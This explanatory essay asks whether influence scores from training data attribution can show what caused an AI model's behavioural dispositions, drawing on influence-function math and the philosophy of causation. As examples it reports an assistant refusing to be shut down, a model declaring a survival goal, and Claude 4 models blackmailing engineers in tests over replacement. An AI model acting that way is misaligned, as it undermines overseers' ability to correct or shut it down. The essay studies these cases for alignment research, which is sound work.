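# Whether per-document influence scores can establish the cause of a behavioral disposition

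## What an influence score measures and what a disposition is

Training data attribution is the study of which parts of an AI model's training data are responsible for what the model does. One of its main tools is the influence score, which estimates how much a single training document raised or lowered some measured quantity of the finished model, usually the probability of a particular output. Researchers have applied these scores to factual answers, arithmetic, translation, and behavior that looks like a character trait, such as reluctance to be switched off. This last use is the most difficult, because a trait appears across many situations and a score usually covers only one.

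In the Anthropic study *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined an exchange in which a user told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The assistant replied that it did not consent and would prefer to go on existing and learning. The researchers searched training text for the sequences that most raised the probability of this reply.

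On a model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the top sequence was a science-fiction scene. A crew is about to leave a spaceship, one of them suspects that the ship's computer, Hal, is lonely, and Hal asks why they cannot stay. On a model with 810 million parameters, the top sequences included a passage on Anglican bishops after the American Revolution and another on Israeli coalition politics. These sequences shared words with the exchange, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant, according to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers.

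The larger model's top ten sequences cover varied subjects. Besides the Hal scene, they include a man dying of thirst in front of a snake, a household AI that freezes its owner's bank cards for his own good, a legal argument about consent to bone marrow donation, and the story of a car dealer who never got paid for a truck. The search covered only a fraction of the training text, so Grosse and colleagues think they probably missed sequences with higher scores. By default, they also excluded sequences whose influence was concentrated in a few words, treating them as probably spurious.

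The Hal scene can be called a cause of the assistant's apparent wish to survive only if retraining the model without the scene would make the reply less likely. This would have to be true of the assistant that gave the reply, not just of a related model. The effect would also have to extend beyond this one reply to how often the assistant resists shutdown in general.

### How the model came to be

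A training document is a piece of text that a model learns from. Grosse and colleagues used sequences of 512 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a document. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the text, so a higher probability means a lower loss. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient.

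Developers train an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on a far smaller set of example conversations that show how the assistant should answer. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the model learns to give the preferred kind more often. The usual form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

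The assistant that declined to be shut down was a fine-tuned model. Grosse and colleagues computed their scores on pretrained models, all smaller than the one behind the assistant. They acknowledge that the scores are evidence about how a reply became one the model could give before fine-tuning, not about why the final assistant gave that reply rather than another. Fine-tuning could have strengthened the tendency, weakened it, or left it unchanged. Because the influential sequences changed so much between the small model and the large one, the researchers are also unsure how far their conclusions apply to the larger model behind the assistant.

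Some methods cross this gap. In *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2020) derived a score for the influence of pretraining data on a fine-tuned model's predictions. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) applied the idea to language models. The largest model it tested was dolly-v2-3b, a public model with about three billion parameters, and its case studies cover factual knowledge and a stereotyped answer, but not shutdown.

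### The influence function

The quantity that a score is meant to estimate is the leave-one-out effect: the change in the target quantity when one document is removed and the model is retrained. Measuring it directly takes one new training run per document, which, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, point out, is out of the question for large datasets. The influence function, which comes from robust statistics, replaces all those runs with a calculation at the parameters the model already has:

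I_f(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Here z is the training document, θ* is the trained parameters, L is the loss, and f is the target quantity. In the shutdown study, f is the log-probability of the assistant's reply given the user's message.

The formula measures how fast the target f changes as document z gets slightly more weight in training. If training minimizes the average loss over N documents, the gradient of that loss is zero at the optimum. When z gets a little extra weight ε, the optimum moves to a point where the gradient of the average loss and ε times the gradient of z's own loss cancel. Differentiating this condition at ε = 0 shows that the optimum moves at a rate of −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*). Multiplying this by the gradient of f gives the rate of change in the target.

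The gradient ∇L(z, θ*) is the direction in which the loss on the document rises fastest, and the minus sign is there because training moves the parameters the opposite way. The Hessian, H, is a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the parameter change larger in directions where the loss is flat, because moving that way barely raises the loss on the rest of the data, and smaller where the loss is steep. The gradient ∇f(θ*) measures how the target changes with each parameter. A document therefore scores high if learning it moves the parameters in a direction that raises the target without much raising the loss on the other data.

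The result, I_f(z), is the target's rate of change per unit of weight added to z. Each document has a weight of 1/N in the average, so adding a second copy of z means setting ε to 1/N, and the predicted change in the target is I_f(z)/N. Removing z means setting ε to −1/N, which gives a predicted change of −I_f(z)/N.

For a model with billions of parameters, H is too large to write down or invert. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer of the network separately and approximates that layer's part of the matrix using two much smaller matrices, one describing the signals that enter the layer and the other the gradients at its output. It then uses data to estimate the curvature along each of the resulting directions, which gives a matrix that takes little compute to invert. With this approximation, Grosse and colleagues could compute H⁻¹∇f once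 for the shutdown reply and compare the result with the gradient of each candidate sequence.

### A case small enough to check

A toy model with a single parameter θ learns the mean of ten data points, nine at 0 and one at 10. The loss on a point z is ½(θ − z)², so the average loss is lowest at θ* = 1. The target f is θ itself, so its gradient is 1. The second derivative of the loss is 1 everywhere, so H is also 1. For the point at 10, the gradient of the loss is θ* − z = 1 − 10 = −9, so the influence is −(1)(1)(−9) = 9.

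Dividing by N = 10 gives 0.9, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the mean by −0.9. The true change is −1, because the nine remaining points are all 0. The formula is a linear approximation to a nonlinear response, so it predicts a change of the same size, +0.9, for adding a second 10. The mean actually rises from 1 to 20/11, an increase of about 0.82.

In this example the error shrinks as the dataset grows. If a point lies 9 above the mean of a thousand points, the predicted change in the mean from removing it is −0.009, and the true change is about −0.009009. Neural networks have other sources of error, such as training that stops before reaching a minimum, and more data does not remove them.

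### Reading the sign and the size

The point at 10 has a positive score because it raised the mean, and each 0 has a score of −1 because it lowered the mean. Similarly, when the target for a language model is the log-probability of a reply, a positive score means that the document made the reply more likely. Papers use different conventions, so readers need to check them before comparing published rankings. Zhu and Cangelosi use the loss on a test example as their target, so a positive score means that the document made the prediction worse. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the loss but drops the formula's minus sign, so a high score again means that the document helped the prediction. It also rescales the scores, which then measure how closely two gradients align instead of estimating a change in loss.

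Grosse and colleagues report scores on a scale where 1 means that one added copy of a sequence raises the log-probability of the whole reply by 1, which multiplies the reply's probability by about 2.7. On the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a sequence above 1. In a related case, the assistant declared that its goal was to become superintelligent and ensure its own survival. One highly ranked article, which argued that a machine with a purpose would disable its off switch, scored 0.088. If that estimate is right, one more copy of the article would make the declaration about 9 percent more likely.

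A document can have a high influence score without a sensible connection to the query. For a query about a plan to make paperclips, a sequence made up mostly of the word "paper" scored 0.910 on the 810-million-parameter model. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a document can score high because of a feature that tends to occur alongside the one the researcher cares about. This could be true of the Hal scene, which begins with Hal professing to enjoy working with human beings, since the assistant's reply contains the words "I enjoy living and learning". Grosse and colleagues see little overlap in wording between the two, and they take the role-playing results as support for the view that the model imitates themes in its training text. A ranking alone is not enough to support that conclusion, and a score for the whole scene cannot by itself show whether the loneliness or the phrasing was responsible.

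### What a disposition is

A disposition is a tendency that a thing has even when it is not showing it, as salt is soluble even when dry. In a language model, a disposition can be measured as the rate of a behavior over a stated range of prompts. To measure a disposition to resist shutdown, a researcher could write 200 shutdown requests in different words and settings, collect an answer to each, and count the answers that meet a fixed criterion for resistance. If 60 answers met it, the rate would be 30 percent.

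The definition of a disposition includes the range of prompts over which it is measured. Some of Anthropic's Claude 4 models threatened to blackmail engineers in fictional tests when the models faced replacement. According to Anthropic's *teaching claude why*, the company's alignment training at the time consisted overwhelmingly of ordinary chat, without tasks in which the model uses tools to act on its own. That training had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for the tests with tools. The rate of a behavior over chat prompts would have been a poor guide to its rate in those tests.

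A disposition is much more than one output that reflects it. The shutdown reply shows that the assistant could answer this way once, but not whether it would do so in 1 case out of 100 or in 90. The score for the Hal scene concerns the probability of that exact reply of nearly sixty words.

A document can have a large influence score for one response without affecting the disposition. For example, a model might refuse shutdown 30 percent of the time, using its most common wording in 2 percent of cases and other wordings in 28 percent. Suppose removing a document cuts that wording to 1 percent while the other refusals rise to 29 percent. The wording's log-probability has fallen by 0.69, a huge effect on the scale above, but the model still refuses 30 percent of the time. A document can also raise the overall refusal rate by making a thousand different refusals slightly more likely, even though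 its score for each one is small.

In one test, Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish and rescored the top ten English sequences. Those sequences had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. In the larger models, then, the scores reflected something that survives translation, although the test covered only one request and one reply in three languages.

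In the formula, f can cover more than a single reply. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines its scores for a "behavior of interest", which can be the loss summed over a set of test examples. But f must change smoothly with the parameters, so a count of answers that a judge has labeled as resistance can't be used as it stands.

The origin of such behavior is now a practical question for developers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) returned to the blackmail tests a year after Anthropic first published them. Euronews (2026) quotes Anthropic as believing that the original source was internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The behavior is measured as a rate. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* cites Anthropic's figure of blackmail in up to 96 percent of test runs for some earlier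 models, and none since Claude Haiku 4.5. The proposed cause is a whole genre of writing, and the effect is a rate across many runs. An influence score for one scene and one reply covers far less than that, even though the Hal scene is just the sort of text the company has in mind.

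## Deciding which causal claim is being made

Someone who says that the Hal scene caused the assistant's resistance to shutdown might mean that it made resistance slightly more common, or that the assistant would never resist without it. One claim can be true while the other is false. Hitchcock (2003) argued in *Of Humean Bondage* that philosophers should stop looking for a single causal relation, because events depend on one another in many ways. There are five causal claims to distinguish about a training document and a disposition.

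| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | With the rest of the dataset unchanged, the document made the behavior somewhat more frequent. | The rate of the behavior in models trained with and without the document, over enough training runs to tell a small difference from chance. |
| But-for | The model would not have the disposition without the document. | The same comparison, plus a stated rate below which the disposition counts as absent. |
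| Group | The disposition depends on a set of documents, and this one does part of the work. | Retraining without the whole set, which must remove the disposition, and retraining without the set's other members, which must not. |
| Sufficiency | The document would produce the disposition by itself. | Training on a dataset that contains this document but none of the others under suspicion, and finding the disposition. |
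| Explanatory | Something about the document accounts for the disposition. | Retraining with edited versions of the document, to find which property matters. |

The claim that a story is sufficient "by itself" takes the rest of the training text for granted, since a model trained on one story could not hold a conversation. People who say that striking a match lit it take the oxygen for granted in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) uses the match example and describes a long dispute over whether the distinction between causes and background conditions is more than a convenience. The but-for test does not make this distinction, since the model's English refusals also would not exist without the text that taught it English.

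"Without the document" also doesn't specify what, if anything, replaces the document. Smoking a pack a day rather than nothing can cause lung cancer, but smoking one pack rather than two does not. Likewise, deleting the Hal scene might have a small effect, while replacing it with a scene in which the computer calmly agrees to be switched off might have a larger one. The leave-one-out effect covers only deletion.

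The explanatory claim is narrower than the others because it concerns one aspect of the document. In the encyclopedia's example, adapted from the philosopher Fred Dretske, Susan steals a bike from a shop that catches every thief. She is arrested because she stole the bike instead of buying it, and it makes no difference that she took a bike instead of a canoe. Deleting the Hal scene removes its loneliness and its phrasing together, so deletion can't separate their effects any better than an influence score can.

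### Causes that raise the probability of their effects

The marginal claim resembles a theory of causation that was prominent in the second half of the twentieth century. According to the probability-raising theory, C causes E when E is more probable given C than given its absence:

P(E | C) > P(E | not C)

*Probabilistic Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) describes the theory that causes raise the probability of their effects. Under this theory, smoking can cause lung cancer even though some smokers never develop it. The theory also suits a model that resists shutdown only some of the time.

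The inequality by itself is too weak, because it also holds between two effects of a common cause. A storm is more probable when the barometer is falling, but low air pressure causes both. In the same way, models trained on the Hal scene might resist shutdown more often than other models because their datasets also contain thousands of similar stories. The inequality also doesn't show which event is the cause, because if C raises the probability of E, then E raises the probability of C. Retraining solves both problems because it is an intervention, not just an observation. The researcher deletes the scene, leaves everything else unchanged and looks at what follows. An influence function estimates the effect of a small intervention of this kind.

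A common cause can also hide an effect. If smokers mostly live in the country, and city air is a stronger cause of cancer than smoking, smokers may have less cancer overall than nonsmokers. Nancy Cartwright therefore proposed that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every background context, with the other causes held fixed. John Dupré objected that people would still say smoking causes cancer even if a rare gene made smoking protective for its carriers. He required only that a cause raise the probability of its effect on average. Ellery Eells called the average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept".

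For a training document, the background is the rest of the dataset. The Hal scene might raise the rate of resistance in a dataset full of science fiction and lower it in one where essays criticize such stories. It would then fail Cartwright's test but could still pass Dupré's. Leave-one-out retraining tests the document against only one background, the dataset the developer actually used, so its result may not carry over to the next model.

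Germund Hesslow's 1976 example of the contraceptive pill is harder for the theory. The pill produces a chemical in the blood that promotes thrombosis, the formation of blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis. Suppose the chemical adds 1 percentage point to a woman's risk, pregnancy adds 2 points, and the pill cuts her chance of pregnancy from 50 percent to zero. The pill then adds 1 point through the chemical and removes 1 point by preventing pregnancy, so her risk is the same with or without it. Yet it seems wrong to say that the pill has nothing to do with thrombosis.

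Hitchcock answered the puzzle by distinguishing the pill's net effect, which is zero, from its component effects along each route. In *Path-Specific Effects*, Weinberger defines the effect along one route as the change that would occur if the cause acted only through that route. Weinberger also criticizes earlier writers for treating the puzzle as one about different groups of women, since the effects along the two routes can cancel out in a single woman.

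A document could raise resistance to shutdown on fictional prompts and lower it on office prompts, for an average effect of zero. Scoring the two kinds of prompt separately would reveal this, but it would not help if a document had opposing effects on the same prompt. A story about a murderous computer might give a model words and motives for resisting shutdown. It might also teach the model to recognize resistance as villainous, which could make later safety training more effective. If the two effects canceled, retraining the assistant from the beginning without the story would leave its resistance unchanged. But a score computed on the pretrained model, as in Grosse and colleagues' study, could still be clearly positive because it would omit the story's effect on later training.

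A net effect of zero does not prove that a document played no part, because its effects along different causal routes may cancel out. Researchers who infer causes from statistics often assume that exact cancellation never happens, which is called the faithfulness condition. This is a methodological rule, and some philosophers, including Cartwright, argue that exceptions are widespread.

### One model or models in general

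"The drought caused the famine" is a claim about particular events, while "drowsy driving causes crashes" is a claim about a general tendency. Either kind of claim can be true without the other. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever done it. A golf ball can go into the hole because it hit a tree, but hitting trees does not generally cause holes-in-one.

The claim "Stories about defiant computers make models resist shutdown" is general. To test it, a researcher would train many models, include such stories in the training data of a random half, and compare how often the two groups resist shutdown. The claim "The Hal scene gave this assistant its disposition" is about a single model and its training, even though the disposition covers many situations. Evidence for it has to come from that model's data and training procedure, and a trial on other models can only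 make it more or less plausible.

Claims about particular events are the most difficult for the probability-raising theory. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Billy lets Suzy throw a rock at a bottle first. He will almost certainly throw if she doesn't, and almost certainly won't if she does. Suzy hits half the time and Billy nine times out of ten, so by throwing, Suzy lowers the chance that the bottle breaks from 81 percent to 54.5 percent. Her rock breaks it anyway, and her throw is plainly the cause. Philosophers use the term preemption for cases like this, where one cause produces the effect and prevents a backup from producing it.

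Something similar can happen when developers prepare a dataset, because they often remove near-duplicates and keep one copy. Suppose they kept a short version of the Hal scene and discarded a longer version with a stronger effect. If the short version had never existed, the long one would have stayed in, and the assistant would have resisted more often. By that comparison, the short scene lowered the rate of resistance. But if a researcher deletes the short scene from the finished dataset, nothing replaces it and the rate falls. Anyone making a causal claim about the scene has to state which comparison they are using.

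In an essay on probability-raising, Hitchcock distinguishes actual causation, in which one particular event does cause another, from a tendency to cause. Hitchcock thinks the most troubling counterexamples threaten only theories of actual causation. An influence score is closer to a measure of tendency, even though it concerns one document and one model. It relates two quantities, the document's weight in training and the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "influence" for relations between quantities and "causation" for relations between events.

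### Acquiring a disposition and showing it

When a stone breaks a window, the stone is a cause of the breaking, but the glass's fragility came from its manufacture. Similarly, a shutdown request can cause a refusal, while the training data helped cause the disposition to refuse.

*Three Theses about Dispositions* (Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, 1982) argues that every disposition has a causal basis. This is the property that, together with the right trigger, is enough to cause the behavior or, if the disposition shows itself only sometimes, to make the behavior as likely as it is. In a language model with a 30 percent chance of resisting a shutdown request, the basis would be some feature of the trained parameters that produces that chance when the model receives the request. Training documents affect the parameters, and the request acts later, on the trained model.

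The same event can give something a disposition and cause it to show that disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Anyone who tests the wire by touching it will find a current, although the wire was not live before the test. If a model kept learning while researchers tested it, they could likewise mistake a disposition it acquired during the test for one it already had.

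Prior and colleagues also argued that a disposition is distinct from its basis, since different things can be fragile for different reasons, such as an irregular atomic structure or weak bonds between molecules. Similarly, a model retrained without the Hal scene might resist shutdown just as often because it learned to do so from other stories, perhaps with quite different parameters. The scene would then have helped form the basis of the original model's disposition, but the model would have had the disposition without it. Comparing how often the two models resist shutdown would not reveal the scene's contribution to that basis.

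The last thesis in "Three Theses about Dispositions" is that dispositions cause nothing, because the underlying properties that give something a disposition, called its basis, are already enough to produce the behavior. If so, "it refused because it is disposed to refuse" does not name a cause. Jonathan Schaffer replied that an event can have more than one sufficient cause, as when either half of a large rock would have broken the window. Claims about training documents concern how the basis came about, so they do not depend on who is right.

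### Four hundred documents, any 200 of them enough

Suppose a dataset contains 400 stories about computers that resist being switched off. A model trained on any 200 or more of them acquires the disposition to resist shutdown, and a model trained on fewer does not. A developer trains a model on all 400, and it has the disposition.

Under the but-for test, no single story is a cause, because the other 399 are far more than enough to produce the disposition. This verdict correctly implies that a developer who wants to get rid of the disposition gains nothing by deleting one story. But it also implies that 400 stories together produced a disposition that none of them caused. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss the same problem in an election won 11–0, where changing one vote would not change the outcome, and note that people then call the cause "diffuse".

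The but-for test works better when applied to groups of documents. Deleting any 201 stories leaves 199, and the disposition disappears. But every document in the group must be needed. If a researcher deletes 201 stories and a cake recipe, the disposition also disappears, though the recipe did nothing. Chockler and Halpern's definition of a cause excludes such additions through a minimality condition, which requires that no smaller part of the cause satisfy the rest of the definition on its own. Each story belongs to many groups of 201 in which every member is needed, and the recipe belongs to none.

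Legal scholars face the same difficulty when several people contribute to one injury. One of them, Richard Wright, proposed in 1985 that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, a definition usually shortened to NESS. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, the definition builds on work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré and by the philosopher J.L. Mackie. Here, any story and 199 of the others form a sufficient set, which would no longer be sufficient without that story. Each of the 400 stories is therefore a cause under this definition.

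This verdict fits the idea that 400 equal contributors should all be causes or none. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, reported that most scholars considered Wright's analysis an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. But Wright's analysis does not distinguish degrees of causation. If the dataset held 40,000 such stories and 200 were still enough, each would count as a cause just as fully as if there were only 200 and the model needed them all. That may be acceptable in law, because Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, separates what caused an injury from who should answer for it. A developer deciding which data to remove, though, needs to know how much each story matters.

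The test also needs to account for the order of events. Suppose the model reads the stories one after another, has the disposition after the 200th, and learns nothing more from the rest. The last 200 stories then look like unused backups, but a simple reading of the test counts them as causes because each belongs to a set of 200 that would have been sufficient. To exclude them, "sufficient" would have to cover only what actually took effect during training. The influence function can't make this distinction either, because it uses the final parameters and ignores the order in which the model read the data.

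Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility adds the missing gradation. It is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would make the outcome depend on the cause in question. For one of the 400 stories, the count runs as follows:

- With all 400 stories present, deleting the chosen one leaves 399, so nothing depends on it.
- After a researcher deletes 199 others, 201 remain. Deleting the chosen story then leaves 200, which is still enough.
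- After a researcher deletes 200 others, 200 remain, including the chosen one. Deleting it now leaves 199, and the disposition disappears.

N is therefore 200, and each story's degree of responsibility is 1/201, or about 0.005. By the same rule, a voter in the 11–0 election has a degree of 1/6, because five others must switch before that vote is decisive. Each story would have a degree of 1 if the dataset held exactly 200 stories, and 1/39,801 if it held 40,000.

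The measure gives every story some credit, and less when there are more substitutes. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that it also matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. But the degrees are not shares of the effect, which would add up to 1. They add up to about 1.99 for the 400 stories and to 200 for the dataset of exactly 200 stories. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree does not behave like a probability, although it lies between 0 and 1.

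The degree also depends on what counts as one change. If the 400 stories came from 40 books of ten stories each, and the researcher deletes whole books, then twenty books are enough to produce the disposition and each book has a degree of 1/21. Similarly, Grosse and colleagues cut their training text into sequences, and a different sequence length would have given different degrees. The calculation also requires knowing the threshold, which nobody knows for a real model. Finding it would mean retraining with more and more stories removed.

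### What a score could contribute to each verdict

The three verdicts depend only on where the threshold lies, but an influence score depends on how the target quantity changes near the full dataset, which can differ even when the threshold is the same.

In a hypothetical gradual case, each of the 400 stories adds 0.1 percentage points to the rate of resistance, so the rate with all of them is 40 percent. The researchers count the disposition as present at 20 percent or above. In an abrupt case, the rate is close to zero with fewer than 200 stories and 40 percent with 200 or more. In both cases, no story passes the but-for test, every story passes Wright's test, and each story has a degree of responsibility of 1/201. But an accurate influence score for the rate would be positive for every story in the gradual case and zero for every story in the abrupt one.

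The score bears most directly on the marginal claim, as long as it targets the rate or something that closely follows the rate. The marginal claim is true of every story in the gradual case and of none in the abrupt case. The score can also count against a but-for claim. If the rate is 20 points above the line and deleting a story would lower the rate by 0.1 points, the disposition does not depend on that story.

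In the gradual case, the scores are enough to calculate the degree of responsibility. Deleting 200 stories at 0.1 points each lowers the rate to exactly 20 percent, and one more deletion takes it below 20 percent, which again gives 1/201. This works only because the effects are additive. In the abrupt case, a researcher who added up 400 zeros would conclude that the stories had nothing to do with the disposition, even though deleting 201 of them would end it. A score of zero is therefore no evidence against the group claim, or against Wright's verdict, unless other evidence rules out such a threshold.

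If the target is the log-probability of a single reply, the error can be in the opposite direction, because one wording can become more common while the overall rate of resistance stays the same. In the abrupt case, all 400 scores could be positive and correct, but deleting any 200 of the stories would leave that rate at 40 percent.

A score is of little use for the sufficiency claim, because it describes what a story adds when the other 399 are present. A story on its own might have no effect, as in the abrupt case, or a larger effect than it has among many similar ones. For the explanatory claim, high scores on all 400 stories would be a reason to look for something they share. That could be the defiance, the spaceships, or a habit of giving the computer the last word. A researcher would have to rewrite the stories and train again to find out which.

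## Choosing whether to score one completion or a rate of behavior

An influence score can support a claim about a disposition only if the quantity it targets rises and falls with the disposition. The probability of one completion (one particular answer to a prompt) often does not, so even an exactly correct score for it often cannot support such a claim.

Suppose a model answers a shutdown request in one of three ways. It refuses in wording A, refuses in wording B, or complies. Adding a document to the training data changes the probabilities as follows:

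| Answer | Without the document | With the document | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, wording A | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.69 |
| Refusal, wording B | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.69 |
| Compliance | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.08 |
| Any refusal | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.13 |

A researcher would rank this document among the strongest causes of refusal after sampling wording A, and among the strongest influences against refusal after sampling wording B. Both rankings would be correct for the wording scored, but neither would measure the drop in the model's overall refusal rate from 40 to 35 percent. More accurate scores for wording A would not help, because the error is in scoring one wording instead of the refusal rate.

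The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so the probability of wording A can rise at the expense of other refusals. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes the same problem in multiple-choice tests. For example, "computer" and "PC" can express the same answer, but they split its probability, so the probability of either string understates that of the answer.

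Something similar has happened in real training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers by raising the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". They then used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests. In more than 70 percent of the pairs, both answers were refusals. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. A target defined as the difference in log-probability between two refusals could therefore have risen while the disposition to refuse weakened.

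A score for a single completion can also reflect its form, such as length or layout, instead of its meaning. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) wrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true/false, lettered options and JSON. They compared the gradients by their cosine, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. After a correction for noise, the cosine was near 0.4 for different benchmarks with the same kind of answer format, but near 0 for the same benchmark in different kinds of format.

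The experiment used plain gradient similarity, without the Hessian, and tested short answers to English questions. It doesn't show that influence functions make the same error on long replies, such as the one about shutdown that Grosse and colleagues studied.

### The rate and its gradient

The alternative is to make the disposition itself the target. Let P be the chosen range of prompts and π_θ(y|x) the probability that a model with parameters θ gives answer y to prompt x. Let b(x, y) be 1 if the answer shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. The disposition is then the expected rate

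R(θ) = E_{x∼P} E_{y∼π_θ(·|x)} [b(x, y)]

where E stands for an average, first over the answers the model would give to a prompt and then over prompts.

For a single prompt, the rate is the sum of π_θ(y|x) b(x, y) over all possible answers. The label b does not depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities need differentiating. The chain rule gives ∇π = π ∇log π, and putting this into the sum turns it back into an average over the model's own answers:

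∇R(θ) = E_{x∼P} E_{y∼π_θ(·|x)} [b(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)]

A score for a single completion would use that completion's gradient, ∇log π_θ(y|x). To estimate the gradient of the rate, a researcher samples many completions, has a judge label them, and averages their gradients, weighted by the labels. The judge can be a person or another model because the estimate doesn't require differentiating the label. The expected rate changes smoothly with the parameters, even though a count of labeled answers does not.

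The influence formula is linear in the target's gradient, so a document's score for the rate is the same weighted average of its scores for single completions. A document with one-hundredth of the effect in the table, which is small enough for a linear estimate, can serve as a check. It changes the log-probability of wording A by about +0.01 and that of wording B by about −0.005. Weighting each change by how often the model gives that answer yields 0.10 × 0.01 − 0.30 × 0.005 = −0.0005. The refusal rate therefore falls by 0.05 percentage points, which is one-hundredth of the fall from 40 to 35 percent.

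Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, call this calculation the policy gradient. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, used both kinds of target on reinforcement learning agents. One target was the log-probability of a single action. The other was a proxy for the agent's expected total reward, and weighted each action's log-probability by how much better than average the action was. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric*, used the policy gradient to choose fine-tuning data. They argued that lowering the loss on reference answers does not necessarily improve performance, such as the share of programs that pass their tests. Their selections outperformed selections based on loss.

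### Subtracting the average for each prompt

Researchers usually subtract the prompt's own average from the label before weighting. If b̄(x) is the rate of the behavior on prompt x, the gradient becomes

∇R(θ) = E_{x∼P} E_{y∼π_θ(·|x)} [(b(x, y) − b̄(x)) ∇log π_θ(y|x)]

The two versions are equal because the average of ∇log π over all of a model's answers is zero. That average is the gradient of the sum of the probabilities, and the sum is always 1.

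With a small sample of answers, however, the subtraction matters. Suppose a researcher samples ten answers to one prompt and four are refusals. All ten are in fluent English, so each gradient contains a component that makes fluent English more likely. Without the subtraction, each refusal has a weight of 1 and each compliant answer a weight of 0. The total then contains four copies of the fluent-English component, and documents can score high merely for being well written. With the subtraction, the weights are 0.6 and −0.4. The fluent-English component cancels, because 4 × 0.6 − 6 × 0.4 = 0, while anything found only in the refusals remains. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) centers a judge's scores in this way to trace harmful answers to fine-tuning data.

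The average has to be computed separately for each prompt. If the overall refusal rate is 40 percent and the model refuses a prompt about a spaceship nine times out of ten, subtracting 0.4 gives most of that prompt's completions positive weights. Documents about spaceships would then score high whether or not they affected refusal.

Centering cannot remove a feature that differs between the two kinds of answer, so if refusals are shorter than compliant answers, the target still favors short answers. When the behavior is rare, many prompts also contribute nothing to the gradient because all their answers have the same label. At a rate of 1 percent, ten samples contain no example of the behavior about 90 percent of the time. A researcher would need hundreds of samples per prompt, or a very large number of prompts, to get a usable gradient.

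### Prompts, judge and threshold

A score for a rate depends on three choices that are easy to overlook, and any of them can reverse its sign.

Suppose a document raises resistance to shutdown by 2 percentage points on fictional prompts and lowers it by 4 points on office prompts. With 150 fictional prompts and 50 office prompts, the document raises the average rate by 0.5 points. With 100 of each, it lowers the rate by 1 point. Neither mix is wrong, so whether the document made the model more resistant depends on the mix. Researchers should therefore choose the set of prompts before they see any scores.

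The measured rate depends on what the judge counts as the behavior. In the three-answer example, suppose wording B is a polite deflection ("Perhaps we could discuss this tomorrow") and the judge labels it as compliance. The measured refusal rate then rises from 10 to 20 percent, while the true rate falls from 40 to 35 percent. Random labeling errors mostly add noise, but errors that favor one wording reintroduce the bias of scoring a single completion.

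Comparing judges can expose some of these errors. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) had gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4.1-mini judge the same answers from a third model for three traits. Both judges' scores followed similar curves as the researchers artificially strengthened each trait. This is reassuring about averages, but a rate gradient also needs correct labels on individual answers, and two judges can agree on an average while disagreeing about those labels.

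When a judge gives graded scores, a threshold turns them into labels. Suppose a document moves one answer in five from 45 to 55 on a scale of 0 to 100. The rate of the behavior rises by 20 percentage points with a threshold of 50 but doesn't change with a threshold of 40 or 60. The mean score rises by 2 whatever the threshold. If a causal claim holds at just one threshold, it concerns borderline answers. Paulo and colleagues, who counted answers below 3 on a scale of 0 to 9 as misaligned, got qualitatively similar results with slightly different thresholds and with the average score.

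An influence score for the rate of a behavior does not depend on the threshold below which the disposition counts as absent.

### Scoring a direction inside the model

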